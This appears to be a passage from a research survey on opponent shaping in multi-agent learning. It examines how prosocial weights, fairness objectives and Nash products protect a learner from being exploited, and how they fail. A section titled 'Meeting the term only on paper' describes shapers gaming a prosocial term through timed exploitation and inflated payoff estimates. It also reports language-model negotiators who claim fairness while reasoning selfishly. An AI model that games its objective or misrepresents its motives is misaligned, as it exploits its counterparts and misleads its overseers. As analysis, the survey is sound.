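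McKee and colleagues credit the mixture of angles for the higher median returns of the mixed populations (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). Their design doesn't quite support this because they trained no uniform populations at 60° or 75°, so the good results of mixed populations with those mean angles could come from the angle itself. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the totals differ by less than the spread between runs.

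Besides the angle, McKee and colleagues had to set the strength of the penalty, $k$. They chose the value that gave the highest total in an earlier sweep with uniform 90° populations, then used it at every angle. The agents still behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets, so a target of 75° does not amount to a weight of $\tan 75°$, or 3.7.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used the linear version of SVO, which does correspond to a weight. They trained agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° together in two-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. At −15° an agent gains slightly from the other's losses. Agents with higher angles cooperated more in all three games. With the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator should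 stop increasing an agent's SVO-weighted reward at about 34°. They tested no angles between 0° and 60°, so the experiment does not show where behaviour changed.

Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents and trained a selfish naive learner against them. In Stag Hunt, the learner learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defected against everyone, because the frozen agents had learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what their partner did. Raising the angle had only changed how often they cooperated. A shaper with the same angle might act differently, since it has a reason to make its cooperation conditional, so these sweeps are a poor guide to the weight a shaper needs.

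Sweeping the weight for a shaper would require a set of complete learning runs at each value, against learners similar to those the shaper will meet later. The designer would also have to choose how to score the runs. If the score is the total payoff, exploiting the learner can look like an improvement, because it can also raise the total. The score therefore has to include the learner's own payoff, and deciding how much that payoff should count is much the same problem as choosing $w$.

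### Calculating a threshold

In a simple game the designer can calculate the weight directly. In the running game the threshold is one third, or an angle of about 18.4°. Above it, the shaper's objective no longer favors exploiting a cooperator, and cooperation is dominant in a single round, meaning it is better whatever the learner does. The same threshold applies to the extortionate policy described earlier, which earns the shaper two thirds of a point more than mutual cooperation and the learner two points less.

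The two conditions coincide here because cooperating always costs the shaper 1 point and gives the learner 3. For other payoffs, let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting alone and $S$ for cooperating alone. The shaper stops exploiting a cooperator when

$$w > \frac{T-R}{R-S},$$

and it starts cooperating with a defector when

$$w > \frac{P-S}{T-P}.$$

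In the prisoner's dilemma used by Madhushani and colleagues, where $R=3$, $S=0$, $T=5$ and $P=1$, these thresholds are $2/3$ and $1/4$. A shaper with $w=0.5$ that considered only the current round would defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, which is the reverse of tit-for-tat.

The weight also has an upper limit in the running game. At a weight of 3 or more, restored cooperation no longer makes up for what the shaper loses by punishing, so the useful weights for a patient shaper lie between one third and 3.

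Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, define a threshold for games of any size. They give each player its own payoff plus a fraction $\phi$ (their $\alpha$) of the total payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest $\phi$ at which some outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing only its own action. They find it by dividing the player's gain from each beneficial deviation by the group's loss. In the running game, a player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 1 while the total falls from 6 to 4, so the selfishness level is one half. Because the total already includes the player's own payoff, a fraction $\phi$ corresponds to $w=\phi/(1+\phi)$, which in this game is again one third.

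The required weight can depend on the size of the group. Suppose $n$ players contribute to a pool that is multiplied by $c$ and split equally among them. The selfishness level is then $(1-c/n)/(c-1)$. Balaguer and colleagues' allocation game has four players and a factor of 1.6, so its selfishness level is 1, and each player would need a weight of one half on every other player. In a very large group with the same factor, the weight would approach 0.625. For some games, no weight is enough. Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level in Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and in their model of the tragedy of the commons.

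A low selfishness level doesn't guarantee a good result, because the definition requires only that *some* equilibrium be optimal. Stag Hunt has a level of zero because hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium, but in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments, most pairs of naive language-model learners ended up hunting hare.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) set the stricter requirement that cooperation be dominant for every player. Before the game, the players sign a contract under which each keeps a share of its payoff and divides the rest among the others. The aim is to find the largest share players can keep while meeting the requirement. For a prisoner's dilemma with the running game's payoffs, that share is three quarters. Each player then has three times the stake in its own payoff that it has in the other's, so $w$ is again one third. In the paper's Stag Hunt, players can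 keep only two thirds, which corresponds to a weight of one half, whereas the selfishness level would suggest a weight of zero.

With more players, it also matters who shares payoff with whom. In one three-player game from Willis and colleagues, each player's cooperation benefits only the next player in a circle. Each player can keep only three fifths of its payoff if everyone shares equally with everyone, but three quarters if each shares only with the player whose cooperation it depends on. Willis and colleagues find such arrangements with a linear program.

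Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, calculate a threshold for an objective that also considers how payoffs are divided. Each agent maximizes $\log u_s + w\log u_l$, so a point counts for more when it goes to whoever has less. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium between two such agents when

$$w \ge \frac{\log T-\log R}{\log R-\log S}.$$

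In the running game $S$ is zero, so its logarithm is undefined. The threshold approaches zero as $S$ does, which would mean that the slightest concern for the learner prevents exploitation. This result depends entirely on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to every payoff raises the threshold to 0.16, and adding 10 raises it to 0.28, although neither change affects what anyone gains or loses by any choice.

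The logarithms do have the advantage that they can make a shaper prefer to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, even in a single round. No constant weight on the plain payoffs does this in the running game. With 1 added to every payoff, the shaper stops exploiting a cooperator at a weight of 0.16 but doesn't start cooperating with a defector until 0.76, so it has this preference between the two weights. The gap exists because a shaper that lets a defector exploit it becomes the poorer of the two, and its own losses then count for more.

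### When only the shaper is altruistic

Apt and Schäfer derive their threshold by assuming that every player has the weight, and Willis and colleagues derive theirs by assuming that every player has signed the contract. When a shaper meets a selfish learner, only the shaper has the weight. The learner still gains a point by defecting, whatever the shaper's weight, so we can use the thresholds to predict how the shaper will treat a cooperator, but not whether the learner will cooperate.

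Actual payments do change the learner's incentives, but they have to be larger when only the shaper pays. In the running game, cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 point and raises the shaper's by 3, so the learner gains only if it receives more than a third of the shaper's payoff. When both players share, the threshold falls to a quarter. One-sided payments also leave the shaper with an incentive to defect, because the learner shares none of its own payoff in return.

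One-sided altruism can even lower the total payoff. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, call this altruistic perversity. They study large populations in which some agents maximize their own payoff and the rest choose whichever action would raise average welfare, given what everyone else is doing. If a fraction $x$ of the population cooperates, average welfare is

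$$W(x) = P + (S+T-2P)\,x + (R+P-S-T)\,x^2.$$

In one of their examples, $R=21$, $S=1$, $T=22$ and $P=20$. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 1 instead of the 20 from mutual defection, and mutual cooperation pays only 21. Average welfare is 20 if nobody cooperates, falls to about 16 when 47% do, and rises to 21 if everyone does. Suppose half the population is altruistic and all the altruists cooperate. Average welfare is then 16, a fifth lower than in a wholly selfish population. No altruist has a reason to change, because one more defector would lower welfare slightly further. If fewer than 47% were altruists, they would all defect like everyone else, and welfare would stay at 20.

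Hill and colleagues prove that this can happen only if $W$ is convex, which requires $R+P > S+T$. Cooperation then benefits the group mainly when many others cooperate too. In the running game both sums are 4, so welfare is the straight line $1+2x$. Every additional cooperator raises it by the same amount, so altruism can't backfire in this way.

The same payoffs are a hard case for a single shaper facing one selfish learner. If both players were altruistic, a weight just above 0.05 would make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. But if the learner is selfish and defects, a shaper with this weight also defects, and both stay at 20. The shaper would cooperate with a defector only if its weight exceeded 9.5, and it would then give up 19 points a round for the learner to gain 2. Neither weight produces mutual cooperation in single rounds. The shaper has to teach the learner by making its own cooperation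 conditional on the learner's. A weight just above 0.05 is then useful because it removes the shaper's incentive to exploit a learner that has started to cooperate.

The results on altruistic perversity concern equilibria and don't cover how agents would learn to reach them. They are a reason to be careful about copying a threshold from one setting to another, but they give little evidence of how often shapers would run into the problem.

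### Adjusting the weight during play

If the right weight varies with the game and the partner, an agent could try to learn it. In preference-based opponent shaping, Qiao and colleagues have each agent update its policy with Stable Opponent Shaping under its current weight and then update the weight itself. In terms of payoffs (they use losses), let $U_s=V_s+wV_l$ be the shaper's current objective. The weight changes by

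$$\Delta w = \varepsilon\eta\,\bigl[\nabla_s U_s\cdot\nabla_s V_l \;+\; K\,\nabla_l U_s\cdot\nabla_l V_s\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size for policies and $\varepsilon$ the much smaller one for weights. The first product is positive when the changes to the shaper's policy that help the learner also raise the shaper's current objective. The second anticipates goodwill in return. The number $K$ is an estimate, from the recent history of both weights, of how much the other agent's weight rises when the shaper's does. A higher weight would move the other agent's policy in the shaper's favour, and the second product measures what that is worth.

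Two agents using the method generally did well together. The table shows averages from 100 runs per game, with losses converted to payoffs.

| Game | Learned weights | Payoffs with learned weights | Payoffs of two selfish LOLA agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.24, 0.26 | −1.31, −1.31 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.61, 0.65 | −1.00, −1.00 | −1.00, −1.00 |
| Ultimatum | 1.49, 1.40 | 5.66, 4.33 | 6.98, 2.89 |
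| Stag Hunt | 9.26, 9.24 | 3.99, 3.99 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.04, −0.04 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

In the Ultimatum game, one agent proposes to split ten dollars either equally or eight to two, and the other can reject the unequal offer. Learned weights brought the division closer to equal. In 5,000 randomly generated two-player games, the method's joint payoff was 2.84, compared with 2.57 to 2.59 for the selfish methods.

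The weights are hard to interpret. Qiao and colleagues show that once both policies have settled, the two weights keep moving until their product is 1, which makes the agents' objectives equivalent. But if all the gradients vanish first, the weights stop wherever they are. The weight of about 9 in Stag Hunt, for example, could carry over badly to a new partner. In their version of the game, a lone stag hunter gets −10 instead of the 1 it would get from hare, while its partner gets 3 instead of 1. An agent with a weight above 5.5 would accept losing 11 points so that its partner gains 2.

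Against selfish learners, the sign of the weight varied by game. In the tandem game, it stayed positive while LOLA exploited the method. In Stag Hunt, it turned negative against LOLA and two other selfish methods, and both players ended up choosing hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, it turned negative only against Competitive Gradient Descent, one of the same three methods, and the outcome was worse than against the other two.

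A calculation in the running game suggests what would happen with a naive learner. If the shaper and the learner cooperate at rates that don't depend on past rounds, the bracket in the update equals

$$3(3w-1) + 3K(3-w).$$

A selfish learner never changes its weight, so the correct value of $K$ is zero. The shaper's weight then rises if it is above one third and falls if it is below. A shaper that starts out selfish or only mildly prosocial ends up with a negative weight and gains from the learner's losses. The published rule for estimating $K$ may fail to detect that the learner is selfish. As written, it sets $K$ to 1 when the recorded changes in the weights are too small to compare, which is always the case if one weight stays at zero. The bracket is then $6(w+1)$, and the shaper's weight keeps rising even though the learner's weight never rises in response.

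A weight tuned this way does not reliably protect the learner. An agent that starts at $w=0$ judges every change by its own payoff, so $w$ grows only if helping the learner raises that payoff or if the learner seems likely to reciprocate. A learner that meets neither condition gets no protection, and it is the one most exposed to exploitation. A designer could set a minimum weight and let the shaper learn only how far to go above it, but would have to choose the minimum some other way. The method also needs the learner's payoff function and gradients, and Qiao and colleagues doubt that the estimate of $K$ would work with more than two players.

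### Starting from an ethical standard

A designer can also decide first how much each agent's interests should count, then set the weight to match. Counting them equally means $w=1$. This choice is impartial, but it leaves the shaper open to the exploitation described earlier unless the shaper plans far enough ahead.

The Nash product, which is $(u_s-1)(u_l-1)$ in the running game, offers a different kind of equality. The shaper maximizes it among outcomes that leave neither agent below the baseline. A third standard gives priority to the worse-off agent. In its extreme form, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the shaper maximizes the lower of the two payoffs. In a milder form, the shaper maximizes the sum of the square roots of the payoffs, so a point counts for more when it goes to the agent with less.

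Priority to the worse off also protects the shaper. When the learner defects in the running game, the lower payoff is 0 if the shaper cooperates and 1 if it defects, so the shaper prefers to defect. When the learner cooperates, the lower payoff is 3 if the shaper cooperates and 0 if it defects, so the shaper prefers to cooperate. Maximising the lower payoff therefore favours the same replies as tit-for-tat. If the shaper instead maximises the sum of the square roots of the payoffs, it is indifferent between tolerating and punishing a defector, since both give a sum of 2. Willis and colleagues similarly note that if welfare means the lowest payoff, the prisoner's dilemma no longer fits their definition of a social dilemma, because cooperating with a defector can lower welfare.

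Xu and colleagues compared two training objectives with seven ordinary learners in Cleanup. When every agent maximized the sum of everyone's returns, the group collected about 40 apples per episode and only two agents learned to harvest. The Gini coefficient was close to 0.8, which is very unequal. When every agent maximized the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which ranks outcomes the same way as the product of the returns, the group collected about 120 apples and divided them fairly evenly. They argue that under a plain sum, an agent's reward depends little on its own actions, so agents get stuck in specialized roles. The logarithmic objective divides each agent's contribution to the learning signal by that agent's expected return, which reduces the influence of agents already doing well.

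Their sweep over weights in the same game is a reason to be cautious about training directly with the weight a standard prescribes. With the logarithmic objective, agents that put a weight of 0.7 on each other's returns collected the most apples. Agents that weighted everyone equally did worst on both the total and equality, even though equal weighting is meant to improve both, presumably because the same confusion about who earned what made it harder to learn. These results come from one game and fairly short training, and a second algorithm did best at 0.5 but was too unstable for us to conclude much from it. A shaper may also have to train with a different weight from the one its designer thinks is right.

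### Comparing the two agents' payoffs

Equal weights mean equal concern only if the two agents' payoffs are in comparable units. Suppose someone multiplies all the learner's rewards in the running game by 10. The learner still ranks the same choices in the same order. (A gradient learner would take larger steps, but a smaller step size would undo that.) The table shows how each standard scores the outcomes after the change, including the extortionate split, which was 3.67 to 1 before.

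| Outcome | Payoffs (shaper, learner) | Sum | Nash product | Lower payoff | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 30 | 33 | 40 | 3 | 7.21 |
| Only the shaper cooperates | 0, 40 | 40 | below baseline | 0 | 6.32 |
| Only the learner cooperates | 4, 0 | 4 | below baseline | 0 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 1, 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 4.16 |
| Extortion | 3.67, 10 | 13.67 | 0 | 3.67 | 5.08 |

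In the original units, all four standards ranked mutual cooperation first. When the learner's payoffs are multiplied by 10, a shaper with equal weights does best when the learner exploits it, because its weight of 1 equals a weight of 10 in the original units, far above the upper limit of 3. A shaper that maximizes the lower payoff prefers extortion, because the learner's payoff is now higher than the shaper's even under extortion. The sum of square roots still ranks mutual cooperation first after a factor of 10, but not after a factor of 100. Only the Nash product gives the same ranking for any such factor, provided the baseline is rescaled with the payoffs.

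Inequity aversion, which is meant to make the shaper fair, also goes wrong. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, mutual cooperation now puts the shaper 27 points behind and scores −24, while exploiting the learner scores 2, so the shaper would exploit the learner and leave it with nothing.

The calculated thresholds have the same weakness. Apt and Schäfer prove that multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the selfishness level, and Willis and colleagues show the same for their shares, but both results require every player's payoffs to be multiplied by the same number. If only the learner's payoffs grow tenfold, the weight at which the shaper stops exploiting a cooperator falls from one third to one thirtieth. Willis and colleagues say that their method needs a currency that all players value equally.

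Normalization can remove differences that come only from units. One simple method rescales each agent's payoffs so that its worst possible outcome is 0 and its best is 1. In the running game, this divides the shaper's payoffs by 4 and the learner's inflated payoffs by 40, which restores the original problem exactly. The rescaling also removes any constant added to one agent's payoffs.

Dividing the learner's payoffs by their full range makes the effective weight depend on outcomes that may rarely happen. Suppose the game gains a rare event that gives the learner 40 in the original units, making the range ten times as wide. The learner's everyday payoffs then shrink to a tenth of their previous scaled values, so a nominal weight of 1 becomes an effective weight of 0.1, and the shaper goes back to exploiting the learner. Dividing by the gain from mutual cooperation would avoid this, but the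 designer would have to know both the baseline and what cooperation would yield, which is seldom possible outside small games.

Rescaling payoffs can't establish that the two agents have equally much at stake. If the shaper is playing for pocket money and the learner for its rent, putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 hides a difference that should affect the weight. The agents' choices can't reveal this difference either, because changing the unit of an agent's payoffs doesn't change its choices. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. The Nash product avoids the comparison, so it can't give more weight to an agent with more to lose. A designer who wants the stakes to count needs information from outside the game, such as what the payoffs buy.

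If the learner or its owner reports the payoffs, equal weighting also rewards exaggeration. A learner that overstates all its payoffs tenfold can get the shaper to cooperate unconditionally. Normalizing the range prevents this, but the learner can instead report that it values only its favourite outcome. If it reports that exploiting the shaper is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0, a shaper with equal weights scores 0.75 for mutual cooperation and 1 for being exploited.

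## Whether a shaper can satisfy the term and keep most of the surplus

Even if a designer fixes the weight and puts both agents' payoffs on a comparable scale, the shaper may still end up with nearly all the surplus. The weight sets the rate at which the shaper will trade its own payoff for the learner's, but the learner's share also depends on which trades the game offers.

### Why a linear weight gives all or nothing

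The calculations in this subsection do not come from the published papers. Take a sum of 1 that the shaper can divide as it likes. If it keeps $x$, its objective is

$$x + w(1-x) = w + (1-w)\,x.$$

This rises with $x$ at any weight below 1, so the shaper keeps the whole surplus. Above 1 the shaper gives it all away, and at exactly 1 it is indifferent between all divisions. No weight makes it reliably choose a 60–40 split or an equal one.

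In the running game, the payoff frontier has two straight edges that meet at mutual cooperation, where each player gets 3. Moving from there towards exploitation gains the shaper 1 point for every 3 the learner loses, so a weight on the learner's payoff just above one third is enough to keep the shaper at mutual cooperation. The outcome is equal because of this game's payoffs, under which exploiting the learner reduces the total. Below one third, the shaper moves as far along the edge towards exploitation as the learner lets it.

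The protection disappears if the agents can pay each other, because they can cooperate to produce 6 points and divide them in any way. This raises the threshold from one third to 1. At $w=0.5$, the shaper would cooperate in the ordinary game. With payments, it would charge the learner for cooperating until the learner had only the 1 point it could get from mutual defection, and keep the other 5. A weight that works in a matrix game can therefore fail when payments are possible, and bargaining over a price consists almost entirely of dividing a surplus.

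The split is all-or-nothing when the frontier of achievable payoffs is straight. With diminishing returns, the weight on the learner's payoff has a gradual effect. For example, if each agent's payoff is the square root of its share of a fixed sum, a shaper that puts weight $w$ on the learner's payoff leaves the learner $w^2/(1+w^2)$ of the sum, which is 20% at $w=0.5$. Few of the training environments in this field have diminishing returns.

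Inequity aversion behaves in much the same way. When the shaper keeps a share $x$ of more than half the sum, it scores $x-\beta(2x-1)$, so it takes everything if $\beta$ is below one half and settles on equal shares if $\beta$ is above it. In the running game the threshold is one quarter. Unlike welfare-sharing, inequity aversion can select the equal split of a divisible sum, but no other compromise.

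The coefficients used in training fall on different sides of these thresholds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the weights of Qiao and colleagues' agents settled at 0.61 and 0.65, which is high enough for the equal outcome in the running game but too low for the shaper to give the learner any of a divisible sum. Training on summed rewards ($w=1$) makes the shaper exactly indifferent to how the sum is divided, so a small error in either agent's estimated payoff determines whether the shaper keeps the sum or gives it away. Madhushani and colleagues' angle of 60° corresponds to a weight of 1.73, at which the shaper would give the learner everything.

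With $\gamma\lambda=0.9$, Hughes and colleagues' smoothing makes their best value for $\beta$, 0.05, act like 0.5 against a steady gap. That exceeds the threshold in the game and equals the threshold in the division, whereas 0.05 without smoothing would be far too low. The comparison is rough because they trained groups of five ordinary learners.

### Extortion that leaves the learner better off

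A shaper can take most of the surplus without ever pushing the learner below its baseline. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how in 2012. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts, they proved that either player in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a linear relationship between the two payoffs, using a strategy that depends only on the previous round. An extortionate strategy enforces

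$$u_s - 1 = \chi\,(u_l - 1)$$

in the running game, where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. The extortion factor $\chi$ is the number of points the shaper gains for each point the learner gains, as *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* explains. At $\chi=1$ the strategy is tit-for-tat, and at higher values the extortioner's payoff is never below the other player's, according to *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*.

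The running game allows a very simple version. The shaper never cooperates after the learner defects, and it cooperates with probability $a$ after the learner cooperates. If the learner cooperates in a fraction $q$ of rounds, by whatever strategy, the shaper cooperates in a fraction $aq$. The shaper then gains $(3-a)q$ above its baseline and the learner gains $(3a-1)q$, so

$$\chi = \frac{3-a}{3a-1}.$$

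If $a$ exceeds one third, both gains grow with $q$, so a learner that raises its own payoff moves to full cooperation. The table shows what each agent then gets.

| Shaper's cooperation after cooperation, $a$ | Factor $\chi$ | Shaper | Learner | Total | Shaper's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 75% |
| 0.42 | 10 | 3.58 | 1.26 | 4.84 | 91% |
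| just above 1/3 | very large | 3.67 | 1 | 4.67 | almost 100% |

A rule that only forbids harm allows every row, and so does a rule that the total must rise, because mutual defection yields a total of only 2. A weight above one third rules out every row except the first in this game, but it would not in a game with payments.

The same gap exists in the theory of cooperation mechanisms. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares four ways of getting selfish language-model agents to cooperate: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. It shows that each mechanism can sustain any outcome of the original game that every player prefers to a given equilibrium, however unequal the gains. In each of the paper's four test games, however, every single outcome that improves on the equilibrium for all players gives them equal gains. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents reach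 an improvement but gives little information about how they would divide the gains.

People sometimes accept extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against extortionate and generous computer programs. When the interaction was long enough and the subjects knew they faced a computer, they eventually cooperated about equally with both kinds, and extortion earned more. Over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues similarly found that people's resistance to an extortionate program disappeared once they knew it was a program. Resentment may protect people less against a shaper than against other people.

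A learner can also make extortion unprofitable by refusing to comply. *Outlearning extortioners* studies such "unbending" strategies. In the running game, for example, the learner could cooperate only as often as the shaper rewards cooperation, so that $q=a$. The shaper's gain is then $(3-a)a$, which is 1.44 at $a=0.6$ and 2 at $a=1$, so the shaper does best by playing tit-for-tat ($a=1$). But the learner gives up 0.32 points a round by responding this way to $a=0.6$, and a naive learner will not accept that loss because it follows its own gradient.

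### Setting the shares with a Nash product

A designer who wants to fix the division can replace the weighted sum with a weighted Nash product,

$$(u_s-d_s)\,(u_l-d_l)^w,$$

where $d_s$ and $d_l$ are the two baselines. When the agents can divide the surplus freely, maximizing this product gives the learner a share of $w/(1+w)$. A weight of 1 gives it half, two thirds gives it 40%, and one quarter gives it 20%. The designer can now choose any division, and a small change in the weight makes only a small change in the outcome.

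In the running game without payments, the product and the weighted sum both give the equal outcome for every weight between one third and 3. Below one third, the weighted sum jumps to the extortionate end of the edge, while the product moves along it gradually. At a weight of one ninth, for example, the product gives the shaper 3.4 and the other learner 1.8, the same payoffs as extortion with a factor of 3.

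The logarithmic objective of Xu and colleagues has this form. Agents in their experiments collected the most apples with a weight of 0.7. In a two-agent division with baselines of zero, that weight would give the other agent 41%, and their low weight of 0.2 would give it 17%. They tested the objective in Cleanup, where agents can't simply hand over apples, so the experiments don't show whether training would produce these shares.

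The product protects the learner only if the shaper can't move the baselines. Suppose the two agents can make payments and divide a total of 6 with equal weights. The learner then gets

$$3 + \frac{d_l-d_s}{2}.$$

The learner's payoff falls by half a point for each point that the shaper takes off the learner's baseline or adds to its own. With baselines of 1, each agent gets 3. If the designer instead used as baselines the payoffs that the selfish ShapeLLM shaper reached, 3.96 for the shaper and 0.10 for the learner, the "fair" division would be 4.93 and 1.07. A shaper that expected this could exploit the learner first and agree to share the gains afterwards.

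A safe baseline might be the payoff the learner can guarantee itself whatever the shaper does. In the running game this is 1, because constant defection never earns less. The learner can guarantee itself much less in games where one agent can attack another, as with the 50-point fines in Hughes and colleagues' experiments. The designer could also measure what the learner earns in a run without the shaper and fix that as the baseline in advance, though it goes out of date as the environment changes.

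Xu and colleagues subtract the lowest payoff that any player can get in the game. The shaper can't change this baseline, but the baseline doesn't account for what the learner would earn without being shaped. If that is 4 of a total of 6, maximizing an equal-weight product measured from zero gives the learner 3, so an objective meant to be fair leaves it one point worse off.

### Meeting the term only on paper

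A capable shaper has an incentive to find policies that score well on the prosocial term while giving up little of its own reward. No published experiment appears to have trained a shaper with such a term and then looked for this behaviour. The closest observed case comes from Piche and colleagues, who ran Advantage Alignment at too high a strength and found that agents improved their score by harming both sides. Agents can therefore learn to exploit the form of a social objective, although Advantage Alignment was not designed to protect the learner.

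A shaper could exploit timing, because a designer might count the learner's early gains and miss its later losses. For example, a learner might choose before each episode between always cooperating and always defecting, picking whichever would have earned it more so far. The shaper plays tit-for-tat for 100 episodes. Cooperation would have earned 3 a round and defection 1, so cooperation's lead grows by 2 points per episode. The shaper then switches to constant defection. Cooperation now earns 0 and defection 1, but the lead shrinks by only 1 point per episode, so the learner keeps cooperating for another 200 episodes.

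Over the 300 episodes, the shaper averages 3.67 and the learner 1, the same as under the harshest extortion. The learner has no regret, since constant defection would also have averaged 1. After the first 100 episodes, however, both agents average 3. A term that counts every episode equally rules this plan out at weights above one third, but a term that stops early, or discounts later payoffs steeply, may reward it.

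Selfish shapers trained with ShapeLLM and M-FOS have already shown this pattern of encouraging other learners and then exploiting them. A shaper might also learn to time its harm around a prosocial term. This is conjecture, but the same training method could find such a plan.

Errors in the estimate of the learner's payoff could have a similar effect. Inflating all of the learner's payoffs only makes a shaper with a linear term more generous, so the dangerous errors are those that inflate some payoffs more than others. In the running game with $w=0.5$, the shaper goes back to exploiting the learner if it estimates the exploited learner's payoff at more than 1 point, when the true payoff is 0. The Nash product is also vulnerable to a constant error. If it weights both agents equally and they can divide the surplus freely, each point of overestimation reduces the learner's real payoff by half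 a point. No one has shown a shaper causing such errors in its own estimate, but an optimizer that tries many policies will tend to favour those for which the estimate is too high.

The shaper can also take value in a form that the reward does not record, such as the learner's time, its private information or its dependence on the shaper. It could even change what the learner wants, which raises the question of paternalism. Delay can also cause unrecorded losses. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between language models that had no prosocial term. The contracts captured 95.4% of the available value before discounting for delay, but only 66.2% after. A term based on the contract alone would miss most of that loss.

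Liang and Xu also used a language model to classify what the agents wrote. It often flagged agents for appealing to fairness in public while their private reasoning was self-interested. The rate varied with the developer of the agent's model and with whether the agent was buying or selling. These results depend on the classifier's accuracy, and some self-interest is expected from a negotiator acting for a client. Still, an agent's appeals to fairness are poor evidence that its objective includes fairness.

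### What an optimizer can take from a no-regret learner

The learners in the most severe shaping experiments were slow and shortsighted, so theory is a better guide to what a strong agent can take from a learner with good guarantees. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies an optimizer that knows both the game and the learner's update rule. The learner uses Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, a family of methods that favours actions that have done well so far, with a penalty (the regularizer) that keeps the learner from committing to them too abruptly. The games are zero-sum, so the optimizer can gain only what the learner loses.

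In such a game, the optimizer can always secure the game's value, which is what it earns when both sides play perfectly. Over $T$ rounds, it can gain at most the learner's total regret on top of that. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find two ways to obtain this extra gain.

The optimizer can play a fixed safe strategy and gain while the learner finds out which of its actions are bad. The extra payoff is proportional to $N/\eta$, where $N$ is the number of bad actions and $\eta$ is the learner's step size, so the optimizer gains more from a slower learner. If all of the learner's actions are equally good against the safe strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, the extra payoff is zero.

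In that case, the optimizer can alternate between two slightly different strategies whose average is the safe one. Each makes a different action best for the learner, which keeps leaning towards the action that was best in the previous round. The optimizer's extra payoff is then proportional to $\eta T$, where $\eta$ is the learner's step size, so a faster learner loses more here. The learner limits its total loss by choosing a step size of about $1/\sqrt T$, which makes both its loss and the optimizer's extra payoff proportional to $\sqrt T$. Over 10,000 rounds, the loss is on the order of 100 points, or 0.01 per round, ignoring constants that depend on the game.

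In random games with ten actions on each side, the alternating strategy works about 99% of the time, but the proof guarantees a gain of less than a trillionth of the step size per round. The practical gain may be much larger, since the experiments support the predicted growth rates. Even so, in zero-sum games the average loss of a well-tuned no-regret learner shrinks over time.

This is less reassuring in games with a surplus to divide. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite auction research by Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg and by Cai and colleagues, in which a strategic seller extracts nearly the entire social surplus from a no-regret buyer. The seller's extra gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds instead of fading. Some of these results concern "mean-based" buyers, which judge each action by its average past performance and so respond slowly when a good deal turns bad, like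 the learner in the 300-episode example. Because the price is a transfer from buyer to seller, a seller with a prosocial weight below 1 would still have no reason to leave the buyer any of the surplus.

To extract surplus, a shaper needs information about the learner. Zhang and colleagues show that an optimizer can steer a learner if it first estimates which of its own strategies would lead the learner to choose each action. The optimizer's best strategy typically lies on a boundary where the learner is indifferent between two actions, so the optimizer aims slightly to the safe side to allow for error. A designer could try to protect the learner by hiding its payoffs from the shaper, but a prosocial term depends on those payoffs, and knowing them gives the shaper much of what it needs to exploit the learner.

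### Stronger language models bargaining with weaker ones

In experiments with language-model negotiators, agents of unequal ability divide real or simulated money. These agents are not opponent shapers, because neither side updates its parameters between deals, so the experiments show only what greater skill earns within a single negotiation.

For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they would sell or buy and at what prices, and Claude agents then traded for them in an online marketplace without further human input. Anthropic ran the market four times. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The employees actually exchanged the goods sold in one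 of the all-Opus runs.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller ($p=0.030$), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer ($p=0.015$). These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic notes that the completed deals were not a random sample, so the price estimates may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding promising trades.

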